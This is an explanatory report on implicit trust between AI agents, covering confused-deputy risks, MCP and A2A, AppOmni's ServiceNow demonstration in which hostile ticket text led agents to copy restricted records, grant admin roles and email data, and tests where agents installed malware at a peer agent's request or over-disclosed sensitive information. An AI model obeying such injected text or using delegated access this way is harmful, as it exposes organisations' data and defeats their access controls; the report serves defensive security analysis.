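# Implicit trust between AI agents as a security weakness in finance, healthcare and enterprise data

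## How agents pass work and context to each other

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides which steps to take and which tools to use. The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as a database query, an email or a payment. The software then returns the results to the model, which picks the next step. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes much the same cycle, in which an agent takes in instructions, uses them to gather more material, processes what comes back, may take an action, and returns a response. The model's context is all the text it reads before it acts, including instructions, documents and messages from other agents.

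In a multi-agent system, two or more agents exchange messages, tasks or stored data to do a job. Companies already run such systems in supply chains, financial services and enterprise IT, according to *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), an announcement from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that hosts agent standards. One agent's output becomes part of another agent's context, and the receiving agent may have access rights that the sender lacks. Acting on a message without checking where it came from, whether anyone changed it, or whether the sender had the right to ask is usually called implicit trust. It allows anyone who can influence the sender to influence the receiver too.

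### Messages, shared memory and delegated tasks

Each agent in such a system has a model, a written description of its role, a set of tools and often its own memory. *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) adds a communication structure to this list, which is the set of links that determines which agents may send messages to which others. In many designs, a central orchestrator assigns tasks to agents and passes results between them. The orchestrator can be an agent itself or a plain program that follows a fixed order. Some agents create sub-agents for parts of a task, so the group can change while a job runs, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

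The simplest way for agents to pass context is a direct message, in which software takes the text one agent produced and places it in the next agent's context. The system's builder can restrict what these messages contain. For example, a programming agent might be allowed to send only code.

Agents can also share a memory, where one agent writes an entry and others read it later. MetaGPT, a framework in which agents play roles in a software company, has a shared message pool of this kind. An entry outlasts the exchange that produced it, so an agent that reads it a week later may have had no contact with the agent that wrote it.

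In delegation, one agent gives another a task, usually along with some access, and gets a result back. The delegating agent sees the result but not the work that produced it, and has to decide how much of the result to accept.

Much of this traffic now uses two standards, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A). MCP connects AI applications to outside systems, including files, databases, search engines and calculators. An agent can use it to discover a tool, call it and read the result. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) contrasts MCP with A2A, which handles communication between independent agents.

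Under A2A, an agent publishes an agent card, a structured description of what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate to it. Other agents read the card and delegate tasks without a person arranging the handoff. A2A also assumes that the other agent is opaque. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the caller gets a card, a task number and the states that the task passes through, but cannot see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. This lets companies work together without exposing their internals, but it also means that the caller cannot inspect the other agent to see which documents shaped its answer.

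### Why a message loses its origin

A language model reads its context as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. A system may keep its instructions and a customer's letter in separate files, but both become tokens in the same sequence before the model reads them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the model has no built-in distinction between instruction and data.

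He draws a comparison with SQL injection, an older attack in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the visitor's text to the database separately so that it is never interpreted as a command. Prompts have no equivalent protection. Developers can mark off the untrusted text or train the model to prioritise the real instructions. Both measures reduce the risk, but neither guarantees that the model won't follow instructions in the untrusted text.

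Prompt injection exploits this with text that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction. The injection is direct when the attacker enters the text as a user of the system. It is indirect when the text arrives in a document, a record or a tool result, in which case the attacker needs no access to the system. In David C's example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV, and the model assigned to score the CV follows that instruction instead.

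Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) report in *ASIDE* that none of the models in an earlier set of experiments reliably separated instructions from data, and that rewording prompts or fine-tuning the models did not solve the problem. They propose changing the model's architecture. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and normally the same word gets the same embedding whether it appears in an instruction or in a document. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data, so the model represents the two uses differently from the start. Models with this change scored better on tests of separation. But someone still has to tell the software which tokens are data, and this is often unclear in messages between agents, which tend to mix reports with requests.

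A message's origin is as hard to recover as its status. A line at the top may name the sender, but anyone able to write into the context can write such a line. In *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025) argue that the model's own processing also obscures where information came from. Conventional software can tag a piece of data when it enters and carry the tag through every later operation. A language model blends its inputs at each layer, so its output has no label to show which input produced which part. This is a position paper, and it bases the argument on how the networks work rather than on measurements, but the difficulty is familiar to anyone who has read a summary of five documents. The model can add citations, but it generates those by the same process, and they can be wrong.

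Software outside the model therefore has to maintain provenance, a verifiable record of where a message or an access right came from. Booth and colleagues list tracking prompts and input sources among the aims of NIST's planned project on agent identity. A2A already supports part of this by handling an agent's identity in the header of the web request rather than in the message text (Red Hat, 2025). The receiving server can verify the caller's credentials there. But the model reads the message, and the result of that verification doesn't affect what the agent does next unless the developer has written code to pass it on.

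### Identity, permission and the confused deputy

Conventional security relies heavily on trust boundaries, inside which components accept each other's input by default, as programs on a company's internal network often do. Ko and colleagues observe that multi-agent frameworks commonly assume that all agents sit inside one boundary, under the same owner and coordinator. Even with a single owner, the boundary is hard to maintain. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) argue in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, a submission to NIST, that fixed boundaries fail once agents share memory, pass authority over tools down a chain and influence one another's reasoning. When an internal agent summarizes a letter from a stranger, the summary looks like internal text even though its content came from outside the boundary.

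Checking a request means establishing who is asking (authentication) and separately deciding whether that party may do this particular thing (authorization). A bank clerk who examines a passport has authenticated the customer, but still has to find out whether the account belongs to that person.

For agents, authentication is further along than authorization. The first stable version of A2A, from March 2026, added cryptographic signatures to agent cards so that a reader can verify whose card it is. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a 2025 paper, pointed out that the protocol specified how components communicate without enforcing authentication, authorization or access rules. A later MCP release, described in Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), tightened authorization.

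A2A lets an agent pause a task until somebody authorises it, and a chain of agents can pause in turn until the request reaches a person. According to the current draft of the standard, quoted in AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), the protocol does not define the scope of the resulting permission, how long it stays valid or how anyone revokes it. It leaves those choices to the agent's developer, the credential's issuer or an extension of the protocol. Under the draft, the pause also does not by itself authorise any particular operation. Booth and colleagues asked the public how an agent could prove its authority to perform a specific action.

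Least privilege, which gives each component only the access its task needs, limits the damage when these decisions go wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give two examples of the opposite, a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The principle is harder to apply to agents than to older software because nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need. It also does little to control whom a component is acting for, since it governs how much the component can do.

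*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates that gap with an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on its own use, and the operators had given it permission to write in the directory where it was installed so that it could save them. The company's billing file was in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing information was lost.

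In Hardy's account, the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who started it and the operators who installed it, and had no way to keep them apart. It should have used the user's authority to write the user's output, but it used the operators' instead. That permission was real, and nobody had stolen a password. A hotel porter with a master key makes the same mistake if he opens whichever room a caller names.

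The obvious fixes did not work. If the compiler refused to write to any file in its own directory, it would block legitimate requests, and if it refused only the billing file, other sensitive files would remain exposed. Hardy noted that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong only when the operators gave the compiler extra permission. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and could pass only capabilities the user held.

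Security engineers now call a component a "confused deputy" when someone else induces it to misuse its legitimate authority. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A developer can fix a compiler so that it keeps its two authorities separate, but a language model takes its instructions and its data from the same stream of text, which leaves no comparable place to make the fix. He therefore advises designers to assume that some confusion will remain and to limit the damage it can do.

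### A reader, a reviewer and an executor

A company might use three agents to keep its records up to date. A reader agent opens and summarises letters, emails and forms from outside the company, but cannot write to any database. A reviewer agent receives the summaries, compares each proposed change with company policy, and approves or rejects it. An executor agent changes the records, acting only on approved requests. This design looks careful because the agent that can change the records never reads text from outsiders.

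Its safety depends on what each agent does with the messages it gets. Implicit trust, in these terms, is the absence of three checks. A check of source establishes which agent or person sent the message. A check of integrity establishes that the text arrived as the sender wrote it. A check of authority establishes that the sender may ask for this action on this record. He and colleagues found in 2025 that most existing frameworks let agents act on incoming messages with no verification at all. Adding one or two of the checks does not make up for a missing one:

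| Missing check | What happens | Why the other two checks pass |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Another program posts an approval under the reviewer's name, and the executor acts on it. | Nobody altered the text after posting, and the reviewer may approve changes of this kind. |
| Integrity | The reviewer stores a genuine approval in shared memory, and another process edits the record number before the executor reads it. | The approval did come from the reviewer, who has the right to approve changes to either record. |
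| Authority | The reader asks the executor directly to change a record, and the executor does so. | The request did come from the reader, and it arrived unaltered. |

Credentials help an agent verify who sent a message, but a valid key shows only that the sender has it. If several agents share one secret key, the sender could be any of them or a thief who copied it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn against both shared keys and keys that never change.

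The reader can also cause a write without contacting the executor, and this case is harder to catch. Suppose the reviewer works only from summaries, and the executor accepts any approval from the reviewer. A letter arrives with text that the reader's model follows as an instruction. The reader then reports that a supplier has new contact details and that a member of staff has confirmed them. The reviewer finds that policy requires confirmation, sees one mentioned in the summary, and approves the change. The executor updates the record because it has received a real approval, from the real reviewer, for a kind of change the reviewer may approve.

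All three checks pass at the executor's end. The failure happened one step earlier, when the reviewer accepted a confirmation from an agent that had no authority to give one. The reader never gained permission to write to the database, but its confirmation still led to a write because the reviewer approved it and the executor had the necessary access. A false statement in the letter, with no hidden instruction, could have the same result if the reader repeated it as fact. To stop the write, software outside the three models would have had to look for the staff member's confirmation in a record that the reader could not write to.

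The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar sequence in an invented scenario with planning, retrieval and execution agents, where later agents accept false outputs as true. In their procurement scenario, the audit logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted agent's identity. The supplier's record would also look legitimate to an auditor, because it would show a permitted change made by the executor after a valid approval.

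## Why agents on a shared platform treat each other as friendly

The reviewer in the supplier example accepted the reader's report mainly because the reader belonged to the same system. Organisations build that reasoning into whole groups of agents when they put them in a shared runtime, a single platform or process that runs several agents, often with the same memory, credentials or directory.

Because the platform launched every agent and one administrator configured them all, a message from another agent usually did come from a program the organisation installed. The system's designer mistakenly assumes that the content of the message is the organisation's own as well, even though the sending agent may have just opened an email from a stranger. The designer then lets the receiving agent act on the message with all of its access. That would be wrong even if the content were internal, since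 many people inside a company have no right to order a payment or read a personnel file.

"Friendly" here means that the software passes messages on without checking them, whether or not the models have any opinion of one another.

Unchecked messages caused less trouble with older software. A payroll program that receives an unexpected value may reject it or crash, but it rarely starts a different task, because its behaviour depends mostly on code that an administrator installed. A language model's behaviour also depends on the text it has just read, so a harmless agent can begin following a stranger's instructions within minutes while keeping the same name and credentials.

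Each agent in a group has its own stream of inputs, according to the law firm Reed Smith's summary of guidance from the Australian and allied cyber agencies. Some of those inputs come from outside the company even when they are stored in an internal database. Large organisations use the ServiceNow platform for IT support, human resources and customer service. An email can, for example, open a case in its accounts payable system, according to *New features and products in Brazil* (2026), ServiceNow's notes for a software release named Brazil. An agent that reads the case finds it in the company's own records, although a supplier may have written the text.

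### Four conveniences that remove the checks

Four common design choices build the false inference into a platform, and each of them saves work for the people who set agents up.

Shared credentials are the simplest reason agents on a shared platform treat each other as friendly. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which the main agent holds one broad bearer credential and passes it unchanged to its sub-agents and tools. A bearer credential works for anyone who presents it, like a cinema ticket. A database that receives one can't distinguish the main agent from its least important sub-agent, so it gives both the same access.

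The second choice is shared state. ServiceNow's agent product, Now Assist, keeps a summarised short-term memory between runs in the same conversation. It also stores memories of past interactions and can add up to five of them to an agent's prompt. Both features are on by default, according to ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* (2025). Shared data can change even without an attacker. ServiceNow's *AI Agents FAQ & Troubleshooting* (2025) warns that the language model transfers data between agents and that the data "may be changed" in the process. It advises customers to adjust a setting on the tools and to instruct the agents to pass data exactly, but such an instruction still relies on the model to keep the data intact.

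Automatic discovery lets an agent that can't finish a task find another that can. Nobody has to draw up a workflow in advance, so nobody decides whether one particular agent may call another. An administrator who publishes a powerful new agent may also expand what every weaker agent in the same directory can do, including agents that passed a security review a year earlier.

The last choice is to let the model enforce the limits on what the agent may do. A developer writes those limits into the agent's instructions, gives it tools that can do more, and relies on the model to follow the instructions. This works as long as nothing misleads the model. Dantuluri and Sundi object that "if the model gates access, a hijacked model grants access."

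### How a help-desk ticket recruited a second agent

In November 2025, Aaron Costello showed several of these choices working together in ServiceNow, a product already on sale. He was then chief of software-as-a-service security research at AppOmni, which sells security tools for business platforms. According to AppOmni, 8,400 organisations used ServiceNow.

Now Assist agents can call on each other without anyone having placed them in the same workflow. AppOmni traced this to three properties, all of them on by default:

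- The language model behind the agents has to support discovery, and both of the models that customers could choose for conversations did.
- The agents have to be on the same team. The platform put agents on one team automatically when an administrator deployed them to the same chat assistant.
- Each agent has to be marked as discoverable, and the platform applied that mark when an administrator published the agent.

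A background engine manages the flow of work and hands out tasks. When it needs help with a task, another background component, the Orchestrator, searches the team for the most suitable discoverable agent. Costello wrote that most users, and even platform administrators, don't realise that these components exist.

For the main demonstration, Costello used two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents. One reads and summarises incident tickets. The other can read, create and update records across many related tables. Only an administrator could use the channel where they ran. Costello then created a user with very few rights, who could open tickets but not read anyone else's, and put hostile text in a ticket under that user's name.

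When the administrator had the summarising agent work on the ticket, the agent's model followed the instructions in the text, and the platform brought in the more powerful agent to carry them out. That agent copied a restricted ticket's contents into the low-privileged user's own ticket, where the user could read them. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and, on a system with email enabled, to send out record contents by email.

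The platform's access rules kept the low-privileged user from opening the restricted ticket directly. They did not stop the attack because Now Assist agents ran by default with the privileges of whoever started the interaction, in this case the administrator. Whoever wrote the hostile text needed only permission to file a ticket.

Running an agent with its user's rights is normally good practice, since it stops a junior employee from using the agent to see more than they could alone. But it protects only against misuse by the person making the request. In Costello's test that person was honest, and the harmful request came from the material. Hardy's compiler had the same weakness, with permission to write to the billing directory in place of an administrator's rights. The message between the agents passed two of the three checks, source and integrity. The third, authority, was missing, so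 nothing compared the rights of the person who wrote the instruction with the rights the agents were using to carry it out.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on during the test. According to ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection* (2025), the feature detected and logged attempts, and customers could choose to block them as well. AppOmni does not specify whether blocking was on. The detector may have missed Costello's text, in which case a better detector would help, or it may have logged the text and let the work continue, in which case a stricter setting would help.

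Costello also found that the attack succeeded only when agents' tools ran fully autonomously, and recommended supervised mode, in which a user reviews each action, for any tool that changes records or sends email. A separate property can force supervised tools to run autonomously, but it was off by default. Costello also advised customers to split agents into teams that each serve one task, so that an agent that reads tickets cannot call one that can rewrite them. Hostile text can still influence the agent that reads it, but the split limits what that agent can do.

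ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it updated its documentation. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* reported that the company would make no other changes. Costello also told The Hacker News that the finding "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior" under certain default settings. With no patch coming, each customer had to find the settings and decide whether to change them.

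On the day it published the research, AppOmni launched AgentGuard, a paid product that monitors ServiceNow agents for this kind of activity. ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour behind the demonstration, so the evidence for it doesn't come only from AppOmni. Costello also said that organisations that haven't examined their settings are "likely already at risk", but this is a judgment, without a count of exposed customers. The AI Agent Index's *AI Agents*, an entry in a catalogue hosted at MIT, classes the finding as risk research, not an incident. The same entry records no published safety evaluations or outside testing of ServiceNow's agents.

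### What ServiceNow has changed since

Despite its first reply, ServiceNow has tightened several defaults over the past year, though its announcements don't describe the changes as a response to AppOmni.

In December 2025, ServiceNow introduced role masking, which limits an agent to the roles that appear both on the user's account and on a list approved for that agent. A role is a bundle of permissions. If an administrator with forty roles invokes an agent approved for three, the agent gets at most three. ServiceNow's Victor Chen explains that customers have to configure the mask. By default, an agent still runs as a "dynamic user", with permissions inherited from whoever invoked it.

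The mask has two gaps. It does not apply to agents that run as an "AI user", a fixed identity with its own roles. Customers can use this option to give an agent elevated access, according to ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents* (2026), so a handover to such an agent can widen access as well as narrow it. Customers can also tick a box that allows all roles, though ServiceNow advises against this in *Define security controls for an AI agent*.

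The injection detector is now stricter. By March 2026 it blocked the response and logged the attempt by default, according to ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection* (2026). Detection is on by default for most of the product's built-in skills, but customers have to configure it for custom skills and those in the "Platform" category.

ServiceNow has also reversed its default on who may use an agent. Earlier releases left agents, workflows and skills open unless someone restricted them, but the *Now Assist AI Agents release notes* (2026) describe a deny-by-default rule. In *Deny-by-default ACL configuration*, the company concedes that the old default had the effect of "expanding the platform attack surface". (An ACL, or access control list, states who may use something.) The new rule applies to newly activated systems. The same page distinguishes customers who have switched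 from those who still use broad "wildcard" rules, so an older system can keep the looser rules.

These changes would affect some parts of Costello's demonstration more than others. The deny-by-default rule would probably not have stopped it, because an administrator started the work and administrators generally have permission to use the agents. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* (2026) says that access lists control who may invoke an agent, not what it does once running. A role mask that excludes the administrator role should stop an agent from granting that role to someone else. Copying one ticket into another is harder to prevent with a mask, because an agent that reads and updates tickets needs a role that permits this, and the mask doesn't limit it to the ticket for the current task.

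The recruiting mechanism is still in place. ServiceNow's *Understand AI agents* (2026), updated in September, describes agents that turn to the Orchestrator when they run into difficulty and get help from other agents. Administrators can choose the chat assistants in which an agent is discoverable, but the 2026 release notes mention no change to the automatic grouping into teams or to the discoverable mark. Adversa AI's *ServiceNow AI Agents Security Risks*, a rating by another security vendor, concludes that role masking and supervised execution partly offset the exposure but do not fully close the attack paths researchers have demonstrated.

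The Orchestrator's default model has also changed. It was GPT-4.1 in late 2025, and ServiceNow's 2026 notes list GPT-5.4 as the default for customers who use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. The newer model may well follow hostile text less often, but the notes include no figures on this, and a better model would not change what the agents can access.

### What a hijacked agent can reach

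Costello tested one product in one configuration. *Delegation Without Trust*, published in August 2026, looks for the same weakness in toolkits for building agents. Its two authors work for VotalAI, which sells a security layer for such systems.

Dantuluri and Sundi start by assuming the worst about the model. An attacker controls everything it outputs, and a system passes only if the agent still can't exceed the authority that someone explicitly delegated to it. They don't ask how often an injection succeeds. They consider four threats:

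- In the confused deputy case, injected text turns an agent's legitimate access to the attacker's purpose.
- In token theft and replay, the attacker copies a credential from an agent or tool and uses it from somewhere else.
- In privilege escalation, injected text leads an agent to obtain or use permissions that its task doesn't require.
- In the case of the compromised sub-agent, an attacker takes over a helper that holds more access than its part of the job needs.

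They derive eight requirements from these threats and rate four widely used systems against them. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen are toolkits for building agents. By default they meet none of the eight requirements, and all four threats succeed against them. MCP does somewhat better because its authorization rules limit each token to a particular server. This partially protects against replay, but the other three threats still succeed.

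The paper rates MCP twice, once beside the toolkits and once beside other identity standards, and the two ratings don't fully agree:

| Requirement | What it demands | MCP beside the toolkits | MCP beside other standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable delegation | Each agent's authority leads back to a grant by a person, with cryptographic proof. | Partial | Partial |
| Narrowing | A handover can reduce access but never widen it. | Absent | Absent |
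| Bound credentials | A stolen credential fails when another program presents it. | Partial | Partial |
| Short life | Credentials expire quickly. | Met | Met |
| Rotation | Keys and secrets change automatically. | Partial | Absent |
| Revocation | Withdrawn access stops working promptly everywhere. | Partial | Absent |
| Audit | A tamper-evident log ties each privileged action to a chain of delegation. | Absent | Partial |
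| Enforcement outside the model | Separate software decides what an agent may do. | Partial | Partial |

Both ratings cite the same July 2026 version of the MCP rules, and Dantuluri and Sundi don't explain the differences, but they describe the comparison of standards as their own reading and invite scrutiny of individual cells. The disagreement doesn't affect the most important result for groups of agents, which is that MCP has no rule requiring access to narrow as one agent delegates to the next.

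The evidence behind the four verdicts varies in strength. Dantuluri and Sundi ran only one of the four systems, LangGraph. They replaced the language model with a fixed script that called tools outside its task, and the calls went through. This shows that LangGraph doesn't block such calls, but not how often a real model would make them. They inspected the code that executes tools in CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the specification for MCP. Running the software would be better evidence, though reading the code is a reasonable way to establish that a feature doesn't exist. They also cite an independent audit by Mellafe Zuvic, which found that LangGraph and two other toolkits don't, by default, check the actual values in each call a model makes.

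Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that none of the three toolkits claims to be an authorization system. Developers can add the missing checks, so the result describes systems where nobody has. Security standards also often go unused or are used incorrectly. The paper cites a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers, in which more than 40% exposed their tools with no authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, a common login standard, and found at least one flaw in how each server used it.

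Dantuluri and Sundi built a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and something it can act on. They then measured how many actions a compromised sub-agent could reach in 2,000 random delegation scenarios. With a shared bearer credential, it could reach all 8,100 every time. When they placed a broker program between the agents and the tools to issue narrower access at each handover and check every call, the sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions.

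Both numbers follow closely from the set-up. The shared credential gives a sub-agent access to everything, and 1.5 is the average size of the tasks delegated in the scenarios. A company with broader tasks would get a larger number. Dantuluri and Sundi accept this and put more weight on how the two figures grow. A sub-agent's reach under a shared credential increases whenever the organisation connects another system, while narrowed access keeps it to the size of the task. This is a sound argument for narrowing access, whether the environment has 500 actions or a million.

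The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its own design and accepted none of 200,000 forged or altered tokens. Each decision took about 2.6 millionths of a second, which is negligible compared with a language model's response time. These results come from a program of about 160 lines that the authors wrote but have not released, so outsiders can't rerun the tests. The authors have not yet connected it to any of the toolkits or tried it with a live model. The measurements don't cover LLM Shield, VotalAI's separate commercial product built on the same principles.

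A broker of this kind also leaves some harm possible within the task. Suppose an agent has permission only to update one supplier's contact details. If hostile text leads it to enter a thief's address, the agent stays within its authority and the broker allows the change, so the supplier's post could go to the thief. This outcome would still meet Dantuluri and Sundi's standard that a hijacked agent can't exceed what someone delegated to it.

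### Does a single administrator lower the risk?

Many organisations would reply that all this matters less when they own every agent, because one administrator decides which agents exist, gives each an identity, reads all the logs and can switch any of them off. ServiceNow makes a similar argument in *Agentic AI security and governance* (2026), saying that its agents are subject to the same access rules, roles and separation between domains as everything else on the platform. An organisation can check much less about an agent from another company, which A2A treats as opaque.

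The argument is right about impostors. On a well-run platform, a stranger can't add an agent to the directory or send messages in another agent's name. Dantuluri and Sundi's results depend on this protection. Their broker binds each token to the identity of the program that received it, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. But when they let the attacker present the victim's identity as well, the stolen token worked. They report this as a condition of the design. Someone has to reliably identify each program, and that is easier for one administrator than for several companies that have to agree on a method.

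Even so, a single owner doesn't guarantee that agents are friendly. CX Today's *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents* reported that Costello's team found a separate flaw in ServiceNow that let outsiders with no login impersonate any user whose email address they knew. Password checks and multi-factor authentication did not stop them. Unlike agent discovery, this flaw was an ordinary bug, which ServiceNow patched in 2025. CyberScoop reported that the company had no evidence of anyone exploiting it before the fix.

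The argument also depends on the administrator knowing what the agents can do. In May 2026, a ServiceNow executive told a conference about a large financial services company that had built 30 agents but couldn't put any into production, because its technology chief couldn't answer basic questions about what they had access to (Fortune, 2026). The company lacked this information even though it owned all 30 agents. ServiceNow has an interest in telling this story because it sells tools for the problem. It has since included one of them, AI Control Tower, which finds agents and scores their risk, in every product on its platform (Fortune, 2026).

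The larger omission concerns agents that are exactly what they appear to be. In Costello's demonstration, both agents were genuine and written by ServiceNow, one administrator controlled the whole system, and the low-privileged user had a real account. Better authentication would have confirmed all of this and let the copying proceed. Dantuluri and Sundi reach the same conclusion after assuming from the start that every program's identity is authentic. An attack through a confused deputy or a compromised sub-agent still succeeds unless something outside the model limits that agent's access.

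Common ownership can even make an agent that has read hostile text more dangerous, because it is often the reason that agents share a credential, are teamed automatically and lack a check between them. Two companies that connect their agents at least have a reason to ask what each may request of the other. Neither AppOmni nor Dantuluri and Sundi compared the two arrangements, so their work can't show which is safer overall. It does show that an administrator who has kept every impostor out still needs to know what each agent has read and what the agents it can call can do.

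## What tests show when one agent instructs another

Access limits determine how much damage a hijacked agent can do. The model itself might prevent that damage by refusing a harmful request, or a request from another agent for more than the job needs, even if nothing else on the platform would block it. Several groups have tested whether models refuse in a single handover, in which one agent sends a message and another acts on it.

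In tests, agents often comply with another agent's instructions. They also disclose more than the task requires and abandon correct answers for another agent's wrong ones. It is much less clear that they trust other agents more than they trust humans, although people often summarise the research that way. A comparison from October 2026 found that they trusted humans more.

### One harmful command, three channels

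The best-known figures come from Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*. They built agents on 18 models and tried to get each one to install malware on a test machine. The command reached the agent in one of three ways:

- With a direct prompt, a person sent the command to an agent that could operate the machine.
- With poisoned retrieval, an honest user asked a question, and the agent looked up a document in which an attacker had hidden the command. The attacker needed only the ability to add text to the document collection.
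- With a peer request, one agent read the poisoned document but had no way to operate the machine, so it passed the command to a second agent that did.

| Channel | Models that ran the malware at least once | Combinations of model and prompt that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | 80 of 108 (74%) |
| Poisoned retrieval | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | 63 of 108 (58%) |
| Peer request | 18 of 18 (100%) | 88 of 108 (81%) |

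The middle column shows the published headline rates. Each model was tested on six versions of the prompt, with up to three attempts at each, and counted as "vulnerable" if any attempt succeeded. A model that complied once is therefore rated the same as one that complied every time. The right-hand column, a tally of the paper's detailed results, is more informative. It shows the peer channel only seven points above the direct one.

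The effect was uneven across models. Six models ran more of the six commands when a peer agent asked than when a person asked directly, five ran fewer, and seven ran the same number. The largest increases were among models that had mostly refused the direct prompts. Llama 4 ran none of the commands from a person or a document, but ran four from a peer. Claude 4 Sonnet ran one from a person and four from a peer. Llama 3.3 ran all six from a person and five from a peer.

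The paper's first version, from July 2025, covered 17 models and gave very different rates: 41.2% for direct prompts, 52.9% for poisoned retrieval and 82.4% for peer requests. The gap between direct prompts and peer requests has since shrunk from 41 points to less than six. A score that counts any success depends heavily on how many prompts and attempts each model gets, so neither gap reliably measures how much more a model trusts its peers.

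Lupinacci and colleagues argue that they isolated trust between agents, because the agents had the same internal structure in every scenario. But the text around the command also changed. The direct and retrieval tests surrounded it with pushy text designed to override the model's caution, while the receiving agent in the peer test got the bare command. A bare command looks more like ordinary work than pushy text, which can itself reveal an attack. The receiving agent's role description also told it that other agents would call on it to complete specific operations. To separate these influences, a person would have to send the same bare command to an agent with the same role description, which the study did not test.

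In a follow-up test, Lupinacci and colleagues gave three of the models a much narrower tool, meant only for checking whether a network address responds. The attack still worked through direct prompts and documents, but it failed through a peer agent because the receiving agent kept only the address. They attribute the failure to the lack of manipulative wording in the peer's message, which means that the result depended on the wording as well as the sender. When they switched to a tool whose normal options include starting other programs, the peer attack worked again on all three models.

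The researchers conclude that agents treat having a tool as permission to use it. This tendency explains the results at least as well as special trust in peers, and suggests that which tool an agent uses matters more than which agent instructs it. All 18 models date from July 2025 or earlier, so the rates are for a generation of models that developers have since replaced.

### How much a trusted agent gets told

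Installing malware is an extreme request. More often, an agent might reveal more than it should when answering a legitimate question. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, using 1,488 conversations ("interaction chains") between a custodian agent that holds sensitive information and a seeker agent that needs some of it. Six of their 19 scenarios take place in companies, and the others involve deep-sea archaeology or a colony on Mars.

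The baseline is the minimum necessary information, which is the least that would let the seeker finish its task. An agent drawing up next quarter's budget needs the team's total pay, for example, but not a list of names and salaries. Xu and colleagues set the custodian's trust in the seeker at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and measured how often it went beyond the baseline. Their over-exposure rate (OER) for a scenario S and a trust level τ is:

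OER(S, τ) = (1 / |G|) × Σ 1[O ∖ A* ≠ ∅]

G is the set of conversations for that scenario and trust level, O is the final output of one conversation, and A* is the minimum necessary information. The term in square brackets is 1 if the output contains anything beyond A* and 0 otherwise, so the OER is the share of conversations with excess disclosure. It does not measure how much was disclosed, so one extra home address counts as much as an entire payroll. In the strictest setting A* is empty, so any sensitive item counts as excess.

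Authorization drift (AD) measures how much that rate varies with trust:

AD(S) = Σ w(τ) × (OER(S, τ) − average OER)²

The sum covers the three trust levels, and the weights w(τ) add up to 1, commonly a third each. If a custodian discloses too much in 1 of 10 conversations at low trust, 4 of 10 at medium trust and 7 of 10 at high trust, the average OER is 0.4 and the drift is (0.09 + 0 + 0.09) / 3 = 0.06.

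Because the formula squares each difference, drift doesn't show direction. In one company scenario, which ran the DeepSeek model on the AutoGen toolkit, over-exposure fell from 0.8 to 0.4 as trust rose, and the drift was still 0.036. The measure is useful only alongside the rates themselves. These are the averages for four models on AgentScope, another toolkit for building agents:

| Model | OER at low trust | OER at medium trust | OER at high trust | Drift |
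|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.0243 |
| DeepSeek | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.0268 |
| Qwen | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.0310 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.0783 |

All four models disclosed more as trust rose. Llama-3-8B, a small model that can run on a company's own computers, matched GPT at low trust but was the worst of the four at high trust. A company that tested only at low trust would have rated the two models as equally safe.

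Over-exposure also varied by toolkit. With DeepSeek at low trust, it was 0.12 on AgentScope, 0.261 on LangGraph and 0.379 on AutoGen. Xu and colleagues rank LangGraph as the toolkit most sensitive to trust, with a drift of 0.0296. This is hard to accept because their formula gives about 0.009 for LangGraph's three published rates, and no choice of weights would bring the result near 0.03.

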